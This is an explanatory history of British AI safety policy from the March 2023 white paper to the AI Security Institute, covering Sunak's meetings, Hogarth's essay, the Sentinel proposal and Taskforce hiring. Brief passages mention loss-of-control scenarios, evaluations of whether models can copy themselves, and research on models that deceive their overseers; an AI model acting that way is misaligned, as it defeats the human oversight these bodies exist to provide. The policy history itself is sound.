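# How warnings of catastrophic AI risk led Britain to create the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

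## What was British AI policy before the warnings of 2023?

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers to the public and to national security. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In March of that year, his government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a policy paper that favoured light regulation, proposed no new law for the time being and ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers later described the Institute as the first government-backed body of its kind in the world in the government's consultation response, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

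### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When the British government adopted the phrase in 2023, the frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. An overlapping term, foundation model, means a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, such as answering customers' questions, writing software and summarising medical notes. Many foundation models are well behind the frontier.

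Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic that kills millions of people, without necessarily ending humanity. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, for instance if AI systems took control of the world and people could never regain it. A minister who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still want to prepare for an engineered pandemic.

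AI might bring about either kind of disaster through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a modest example in March 2023, in which a hacker with little technical skill uses a language model to write phishing messages that deliver malware. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. This could happen if a company let its AI design the next version of itself, and that version the next, until no engineer understood the result well enough to be sure of controlling it. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, warned of this possibility four months later in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office.

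An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a practice computer network with known weaknesses and record how far it breaks in. They might also ask in fifty different wordings for instructions the model should refuse to give, and count the refusals.

### Who decides

The Prime Minister appoints and dismisses ministers, and can create, merge or abolish departments without a new act of Parliament. Both political advisers and career officials work in the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street, known as No 10. Advisers there have little formal authority, and their influence comes from access to the Prime Minister. Some advisers also have a job elsewhere in government. Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and the Institute's chief technology officer until she stepped back from both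 full-time posts at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Government departments write detailed policy, spend the money and answer to Parliament for both. Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that DSIT was meant to give science and technology a seat in Cabinet that did not depend on the priorities of a business, education or culture department. DSIT wrote the March policy paper and housed the Taskforce and then the Institute that succeeded it.

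The security agencies are MI5, which works against threats inside Britain; MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and includes the National Cyber Security Centre. They advise ministers but do not set AI policy. They know things about weapons programmes and hostile hackers that AI companies and civilian departments probably don't, and testing a model for misuse requires that knowledge.

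Select committees are cross-party groups of members of either house of Parliament. They question ministers and publish reports, but they cannot give ministers orders. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), for example, records peers questioning the science secretary, Peter Kyle, in a public session broadcast online. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees, questions the Prime Minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes that committee's session of 30 November 2026, at which Burnham read out parts of a warning letter from the Institute.

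### Why one person's interest matters so much

Departments usually bid for money in spending reviews that cover several years. A Prime Minister who wants to act sooner can press the Treasury for money, recruit outsiders and put them in a new unit inside an existing department, all without passing a bill. On a single day, 30 November 2026, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but gave no separate figure for the testing.

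If a Prime Minister sets up a body by decision, a successor can dismantle it the same way, and Prime Ministers have changed often. Burnham was the seventh since 2016, according to AsiaOne's *Andy Burnham will become UK prime minister* (2026). Within two days of taking office, he had announced the end of DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to the business department, online safety and the government's digital service to the culture department, and AI strategy and the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the Taskforce of 2023, would also sit at the centre of government.

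The stated reason for the reorganisation was that technology runs through every part of the economy and should not sit in a department of its own. Critics worried about lost time. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The move disrupted the Institute but also placed it closer to the Prime Minister.

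Political interest in AI can return as quickly as it fades. In July 2026 Burnham said his priorities were the cost of living, devolution to the regions and social care. By the end of November he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, DSIT published a white paper on AI, which formally set out what the government proposed to do. The department was seven weeks old, and ChatGPT had been available to the public for four months. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, wrote in the foreword that she wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to build, test and use AI, and that the government had invested more than £2.5 billion in the field since 2014.

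Officials were responding largely to complaints from businesses. Laws on data protection, equality, product safety and consumer rights already covered many uses of AI, but firms said they could not tell which rules applied to them or which regulator would enforce them. The problem was worst for small companies, which could not afford lawyers.

DSIT's answer was to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A system that spots superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk even if the machinery belongs to critical infrastructure. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis. In place of detailed rules the department offered five principles:

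- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably, and the people responsible should keep looking for risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
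- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, with the Information Commissioner's Office, for example, covering personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority covering banks and insurers. DSIT argued that a new AI regulator would add confusion and get in the way of the experts already at work. The government would support the regulators through a small set of central functions: keeping a register of AI risks, watching for new ones and checking whether the arrangement worked.

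The plan gave regulators no new powers and companies no new legal duties. The department expected to require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but said it would not do so if the voluntary system worked well enough. Donelan wanted to wait because she thought early legislation would burden businesses. Some regulators told officials that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles, and DSIT's research found that many had too few people who understood the technology.

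The plan was weakest on foundation models, and DSIT partly acknowledged this. Officials wrote that researchers did not agree on how these models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. They also thought large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. Yet they judged it "premature" to take specific regulatory action, since that might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. DSIT did consult on whether the government should monitor the computing power developers use to train large models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, but it did not commit to this.

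Rules about uses also barely apply to an unreleased model, because there is no use yet to regulate. The central functions did not include testing such a model for dangerous abilities.

The white paper does mention extreme risks. In a box on risk assessment, DSIT wrote that the central risk function would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) and AI biosecurity risks. Officials therefore knew of the idea before the public warnings of that spring, but it had little practical influence. In the same box, they explained that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk, and elsewhere they illustrated the dangers of AI with more ordinary scenarios: faked pornography, a biased credit check, bad advice from a digital assistant, disinformation and cyberattacks.

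The white paper also mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced earlier that month in a review of foreign and defence policy. The Taskforce was at first meant to build British capability in foundation models and secure their benefits. When the government announced £100 million for it in April, it still emphasised national capability and better public services. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) compares that announcement with a speech of 12 June in which Sunak presented the same £100 million as money for safety research. Hayward found that the Prime Minister had become more careful to acknowledge the dangers, but that the government had not yet proposed any new regulation.

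On 26 October, days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Sunak still said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In *Government*, an essay for the think tank the Institute for Government, Gill and Shepley (2023) saw a risk that Britain would have little say over global rules if the United States and the European Union agreed on stricter ones. But they doubted that tough domestic limits on developing AI would achieve much, since developers could move elsewhere. The warnings of 2023 left the March policy on regulation in place, and the government set up the AI Safety Institute alongside it without legal powers of its own.

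The main events from the white paper to the Institute's warning of 2026 were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | DSIT publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| April 2023 | The government announces £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| September 2023 | The government renames the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
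| 26 October 2023 | Sunak gives a speech on the risks of AI and declines to rush into regulation |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit, and Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer becomes Prime Minister after Labour wins the general election |
| 14 February 2025 | The government renames the Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer |
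| 22 July 2026 | The Cabinet Office sets out the break-up of DSIT and the Institute's move to the centre of government |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham makes public the Institute's warning letter and calls for humans to keep control of AI |

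## How did warnings of catastrophic risk reach Rishi Sunak?

The March 2023 white paper gave existential risk only a few words, in a box. Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

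By then, people had been warning the British government about catastrophic AI risk for some time. Documents from 2023 confirm parts of the account of how these warnings reached Sunak, but other parts rely on one participant's later recollections or on journalists' unnamed sources.

### Advisers and officials

The earliest warnings came before Sunak took office in October 2022. James Phillips had worked in No 10 as one of the "weirdos and misfits" of Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. Phillips recalled in The Spectator, the week before the Bletchley summit, that his team often spoke with AI researchers at technology companies. The researchers believed they were much closer to building superintelligent AI (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened. Their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict, and they did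 not know how to control those systems.

Phillips has first-hand knowledge of what his team heard, though by the time he wrote about it he had also co-authored a report urging the state to do more about these dangers. We can only infer whether any of what the team heard reached Sunak, who was Chancellor of the Exchequer for most of Johnson's premiership.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, told The Times in May 2023 that the Foreign Office had "talked to a lot of people" and concluded that losing control of AI was plausible and extremely serious. He complained that the government then published a light-touch white paper, as if AI were an industry like car-making. LBC reported the interview in *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). Academics had also put the argument to the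 government in writing. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, warned that human-level AI could be globally catastrophic if its objectives did not match human values.

If Russell's account is right, one department took the risk of losing control of AI seriously before the white paper came out, but this had little effect. Officials and academics could write warnings, but someone had to take them to the Prime Minister.

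Matt Clifford was well placed to do that. He ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious science. According to a profile in TIME, he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023.

Clifford's public remarks date from early June, when he was advising Sunak on the Taskforce. The Independent reported his comments to TalkTV that people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He treated existential risk as a separate matter, which would arise once people had in effect created "a new species" more intelligent than themselves. He also said that "right now we don't" make sure that people can control these models, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser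 warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Some headlines reported him as saying that AI could kill many people within two years, but he objected that they did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. It is less clear what he told Sunak in private that spring.

Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2023. According to his official biography, the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*, he led the work on the summit and on founding the Institute, which he now directs. He had earlier advised Michael Gove, as education secretary, and run the digital side of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. He worked closely with Cummings in both jobs, according to Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. De Zoete clearly helped turn Sunak's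 concern into institutions, but the biography doesn't give the month he arrived in No 10, so it is unclear whether he also helped create that concern.

### Ian Hogarth's essay

In April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups. It opens at a dinner in London that February, where Hogarth asked a prominent AI researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. "It's possible from now onwards," he replied. Hogarth asked whether the researcher should be warning people, and the man seemed torn. At home Hogarth thought of his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

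Hogarth argued that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and that new abilities kept appearing that developers had not foreseen. He also said that very few people worked on alignment, the research that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. He had counted fewer than a hundred such researchers across the main laboratories in 2021, and they made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. According to Hogarth, many people in the industry admitted privately that they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

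Hogarth told governments to question the heads of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build such systems. He also wanted governments to demand a full record of the security problems found in testing, and to let independent experts cross-examine the companies. In the longer run, he wanted the most dangerous work confined to a sealed, highly secure site, which he called the Island and compared to CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. He saw some urgency because models trained in 2024 might use a hundred times as much computing power as those of 2023. He thought governments could still take control during 2023 by regulating access to the best hardware.

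Hogarth disclosed in the essay that he owned a small stake in Anthropic. He acknowledged that other experts put artificial general intelligence decades away, and that the institute founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru dismissed the idea as hype that companies used to attract money. He also predicted that governments would probably not take the risk seriously until there was a catastrophe. Two months later Sunak's government chose him to chair the Taskforce. The appointment makes it very likely that people around Sunak had read the essay, and plausible that Sunak himself had.

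### Scientists speak out

More than a thousand technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, Russell and Hogarth, had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Ministers could disregard the letter fairly easily because few people at the leading AI companies had signed it, some of the signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work it cited disagreed with it.

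Geoffrey Hinton's warnings were harder to dismiss as an outsider's fears. He had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. At the beginning of May he left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). But LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, mocked such fears.

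Later that month Sunak went to Hiroshima for the summit of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. The Guardian dated the change in his tone on AI to that meeting, which ended three days before the chief executives came to Downing Street.

### The meeting of 24 May 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak, his officials and Chloe Smith, then the science secretary. In the joint statement, Sunak still defended the white paper's approach, but also said that AI needed "the right guardrails" and that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion about them. The chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce.

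According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak and his visitors talked politely about economic opportunities before he surprised them by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that likened AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also obtained a promise of early access to their models.

Sunak gave his own account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft president Brad Smith. He said the three men had come to tell him that their technology was improving so fast it surprised even them, and that it brought new risks political leaders would have to deal with while in office. Sunak thought about it overnight and told his team in the morning, "We need to do something about this."

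The accounts differ on two points that matter:

| Account | Witnesses | Who raised the risks | When the summit came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, May 2023 | Sunak and the chief executives, jointly | No name given | No mention |
| TIME, January 2025 | Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting | Sunak | At the meeting, where he invited the executives |
| Tools and Weapons, 2026 | Sunak | The chief executives | The next day, when he proposed it to his team |

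Only one document fits TIME's description of the declaration, a one-sentence statement in which scientists and executives called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed it. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting.

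Sunak could still have known about the statement before it was published. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated it, according to openparliament.ca. Roose reported that the organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then went round the major AI companies. Someone at a company, or an adviser with friends at one, might have told No 10. If so, Sunak was better connected to the people giving the warnings than the public record shows.

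A simpler explanation is that TIME's sources, speaking some twenty months later, conflated the meeting with the weeks that followed. The invitation to the summit supports this, because Sunak remembers raising the idea only the following day. In evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford also told MPs that the Prime Minister decided on the summit "in the summer". Two details of TIME's account therefore seem to describe events in June.

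Either way, the published statement cannot have caused the meeting or put existential risk on its agenda. Sunak also did not need the statement to ask about extinction. Altman had told the US Senate earlier in May that the risks of advanced AI warranted government intervention. In the week of the Downing Street meeting, he and two colleagues proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

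It is harder to settle who brought up the risks. Sunak was in the room and speaks under his own name, but he now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and he told the story on a Microsoft podcast. In his version, the companies raised the risks unasked, which reflects well on them. TIME's version reflects better on Sunak, and readers cannot tell whether its sources worked for him. Both may be partly true if the executives came intending to discuss the risks and Sunak raised them first. The joint statement establishes only that they discussed existential threats that day. If The Guardian was right about the G7, Sunak's tone had begun to change before his overnight conversion.

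### What Sunak said in June

The extinction statement had more than 350 signatures when it came out. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private. The statement gave politicians a sentence they could quote and a list of eminent people whose authority they could cite.

Sunak appealed to expert authority when he opened London Tech Week on 12 June. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us", he said, about dangers that included "the most extreme risks of all". He now presented safety as part of leadership in AI. The week before, as Hayward noted, he had agreed with President Biden that Britain would host a summit in the autumn.

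Asked that day whether he himself believed in an existential risk, Sunak was much more guarded. According to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he spoke first about jobs and misuse, then about systems that could do things their creators had not envisaged, which he said led to "very significant risks that some would call existential". By 26 October he was repeating the substance of the extinction statement himself, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), though he added that people need not lose sleep over it yet. He took the possibility of extinction seriously enough to spend money and political effort on it, but never said that he expected it.

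### The Blair–Hague report

Also in June, Tony Blair, the former Labour Prime Minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to a report with a detailed plan for what the state should build. Phillips was one of its lead authors. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips et al., 2023) argued that the government could not regulate a technology it did not understand, and that almost everyone who did understand it worked for a private company.

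They proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. Its staff would develop ways to examine the most capable models, and would keep some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. The laboratory would advise governments on how close superintelligence was and, if necessary, help to coordinate a slowdown. It would also fund research into kinds of AI that people could interpret and control more easily. Companies might hand over their code and other details voluntarily at first, and later be required to by law.

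The authors noted that DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, and thought it better not to fund Sentinel at all than to give it too little to make a difference. They also thought the £100 million for the Taskforce was too little. They recommended that the Taskforce's chair report directly to the Prime Minister and be protected from the Treasury's usual demand to know in advance what a project will deliver. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, its committee of outside advisers, and redirect the money that the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, spent on AI. Over time, they said, Britain should also set up an AI regulator that worked closely with the laboratory.

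This report cannot explain why Sunak became concerned, because it praised him for having already begun an international conversation about regulation, and the Taskforce existed before it was written. It mattered for what came next because it offered ministers a design that a senior Labour politician and a senior Conservative both supported. The AI Safety Institute closely resembles Sentinel, except that Sunak created no regulator to go with the Institute.

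### Why then, and why safety?

ChatGPT probably explains why the warnings reached Sunak when they did. Experts had been warning the government for years with little effect. Macon-Cooney and colleagues complained that official advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ministers could try the technology themselves. Yet the white paper published amid the excitement dealt mostly with ordinary harms, and news coverage could as easily have led Sunak to concentrate on disinformation or lost jobs rather than catastrophe.

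Sunak's new focus on catastrophic risk owes more to the people he listened to. Clifford set out the reasoning most fully in his evidence to MPs in November. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much. More investment generally produced more capable systems, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular system would be able to do. By default, almost anyone would be able to use it. A government might therefore learn that a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon only after terrorists had access to the model.

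Clifford also mentioned a more catastrophic possibility, in which people hand over more and more of the running of society to AI systems, but his case for testing models did not depend on it. This fits Sunak's cautious answer in June better than the idea that he was suddenly converted. Clifford was explaining a policy he had helped to make, so he had reason to make it sound orderly. But Sunak later made the same main point, that the pace of progress had surprised the companies themselves.

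Diplomatic ambition helps explain why the response took the form of a summit. Since Brexit, Britain had no vote on the European Union's AI Act, which was nearing completion. The White House had turned down British requests for a technology council like the one it shared with the EU. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, saw a danger that Britain would be squeezed between the EU and the US. Neither had yet taken the lead on frontier AI safety, and Britain had Google DeepMind in London. Clifford later told MPs that in the summer his team would probably have been content to put AI safety on the international agenda.

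But prestige alone was a poor reason to hold this summit. Sunak recalls that some of his own people doubted they could organise one within six months on a topic that no such meeting had covered before. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government also judged that concrete results had been far from certain. A summit on growth and investment would have been safer. The warnings gave Sunak's ambition to lead on AI a specific focus.

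With the Conservatives heading for defeat, The New European's *Here’s why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* accused him of building up "Brand Rishi" before he lost his job. When Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage after the summit, some people thought he was auditioning for a job in Silicon Valley. The same paper's *Sunak's toadying interview with Elon Musk* rejected that theory, arguing that looking so keen would put employers off and that Sunak simply wanted to do the interview.

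Sunak's later jobs give the critics some support. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* that by March 2026 he was advising Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Anthropic, though he had stayed in Parliament and kept his work centred on Britain. Those jobs are a reason to treat his recollections with care, but they are weak evidence of what he wanted in May 2023, because a Prime Minister with his background in finance and technology could have expected such offers anyway.

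The policy makes even less sense as a bid for votes. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak admitted that the "easy speech", the one he really wanted to give, would have been about AI's opportunities. He also didn't make AI central to his appeal to the public. He later said in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) that he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming".

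## What was the Taskforce, and how did it become the AI Safety Institute?

On 24 April 2023, ministers announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they planned to spend on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, promised the first public-service pilots within six months and cited research suggesting that wide adoption of such models could triple national productivity growth. The plan included safety from the start, but largely as a way to win the trust that businesses and the public would need before they used the technology.

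By 18 June, when ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair, safety research had become a key focus for the months before the summit. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. They also said the Taskforce would still strengthen British AI capability and find uses for frontier models in the public sector.

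The Taskforce's name therefore changed before its formal duties did. In practice, it had already narrowed its work further than ministers admitted. Hogarth published two progress reports that autumn and did not mention public-service pilots in either.

### A model from the pandemic

Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which bought Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, said in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it began as a small team of officials in the business department who knew little about the drug industry and had few contacts there. In May 2020 Boris Johnson had his health secretary ask Bingham to take charge. As far as she knew, there was no open competition for the post.

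Bingham accepted on several conditions, including a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months. She recruited experts from industry, while Nick Elliott, from the Ministry of Defence, built up the Whitehall side and made sure the team's work was legally and procedurally correct. Ministers later praised the team's "delegated authority", but this did not include freedom to spend public money without approval. The team negotiated with vaccine companies, while officials approved the smaller sums and a committee of ministers approved the large ones.

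The government copied much of this in 2023. Hogarth was an outside investor who worked unpaid and reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director and ran its team of civil servants. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised Hogarth the same agility and delegated authority that the vaccine unit had.

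Hogarth could go directly to Sunak, whereas an official building a research team in the ordinary way would have had to persuade several layers of management, and perhaps other departments, that it was worth doing. Sunak released a senior member of his own office to help. Hogarth also had contacts in the field because he had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. On a visit to California that autumn, he found that researchers he had not known about were urging their friends to join.

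According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the Taskforce was subject to the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of DSIT, and the department's most senior official was accountable for its money. The Blair–Hague report had recommended more freedom. Special hiring rules seem to have come later. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot in which the Commission, which regulates fair and open competition for government jobs, approved exceptions for the Institute's specialists.

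The Taskforce also could not match private salaries, and Hogarth gave different accounts of how much this mattered. In August 2023 he said that neither budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier to hiring, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. By the end of October he was saying that the Taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023).

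The October version is more believable because he was trying to attract applicants in August, though the first few recruits may have needed little persuading. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI to join that month, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. The pay gap still hadn't closed by 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 and that many had given up packages worth millions.

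Bingham complained in her statement that the government had labelled many later initiatives "VTF-like" when they lacked what had made the Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) work. The AI Taskforce did share the VTF's outside chair, experts and political backing. But the comparison was weaker on results, because Hogarth's team had nothing to buy that was comparable to the vaccines Bingham's team had secured and could count, and no obvious point at which its work would be finished.

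### Building a research team

DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. Only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years of experience and had paused his PhD in April to join the department. Hogarth decided to measure progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI.

| Date | Researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
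|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | No figure given |
| Early September 2023 | 10 | More than 50 years | 6 |
| End of October 2023 | No figure given | 150 years | 11 |
| Early February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | More than 20 |

This is a crude measure, because one veteran can add as much to the total as several promising younger researchers, and the total does not show what the team produced. But it did track a real shortage, since the government could not test a frontier model without people who knew how such models worked. Within 11 weeks Hogarth had hired people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit groups that study AI safety. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post.

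Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team's capacity had tripled between the two progress reports. Growth then slowed sharply, with the team's total experience rising by only 18 years from November to January. Two of the best-known recruits also left. David Krueger, who had helped plan the research, went back to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced in October as an expert on social harms, returned to her other projects.

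The advisory board brought together AI researchers and security officials, who seldom worked with each other. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had run a language model alignment team at OpenAI, knew what AI systems might soon be able to do. Three security officials knew more about what an attacker would need: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and leader of the medical profession, was there to speak for people who would encounter AI in everyday life. Matt Clifford, who was also preparing the summit, was vice-chair.

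Ten researchers could not cover everything from hacking to biology, so the Taskforce relied on outside organisations for much of its early work. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyberattacks. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society, and Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems, for instance through models that deceive their overseers. The Taskforce and its partners also prepared demonstrations of AI risks for the summit.

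Researchers also needed large numbers of specialised chips to examine the inner workings of large models or train them further on particular subjects, which companies had and the public sector mostly lacked. No 10's data science team helped with computing power at first. The Taskforce then supported DSIT and the University of Bristol in setting up Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer with thousands of these chips. Hogarth counted it among his achievements in October, but it had not been built yet, so the Taskforce could not use it before the summit.

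### Doubts in the House of Lords

On 12 September Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He said his main objective was "state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to understand AI. He argued that when Britain regulated fertility treatment in 1990, much of the relevant expertise was in universities and other public bodies, whereas the leading AI researchers had moved to private companies. OpenAI had made an earnest effort to test GPT-4 and publish its findings, but Hogarth thought the public should not have to rely on companies to assess their own models.

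Baroness Harding noticed that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. By contrast, the philosopher Mary Warnock had led the inquiry that prepared the way for the fertility law. Harding also doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good safeguards by itself.

Hogarth replied that he had been in the job for only 11 weeks and would appoint more advisers. He pointed to Stokes-Lampard, but this did not really answer the objection, since a doctor can report what happens in a surgery without being an expert in ethics. He was more convincing on priorities. People were warning of serious threats from cyberattacks and biological weapons, the summit was seven weeks away, and in his experience start-ups that tried to do everything at once usually achieved nothing. He also argued that national security affected ordinary life, citing the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which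 disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts at a cost he put at £90 million.

When Harding asked whether this meant the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to catalyse opportunities for Britain, Hogarth said "not at all". He said it would deal with the most urgent risks first and the opportunities later. Harding's description proved closer to the truth, because seven weeks later ministers took the work on opportunities away from the new Institute altogether.

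Peers also asked Hogarth how he was spending the money. He said he had spent it mainly on recruiting researchers, and Harding remarked that £100 million would buy quite a lot of them. When the committee's chair pressed him on what the public would get in return, Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average person felt safer and saw some tangible benefit in daily life. Neither would be easy to measure, and he was putting off the part of his job that involved delivering tangible benefits.

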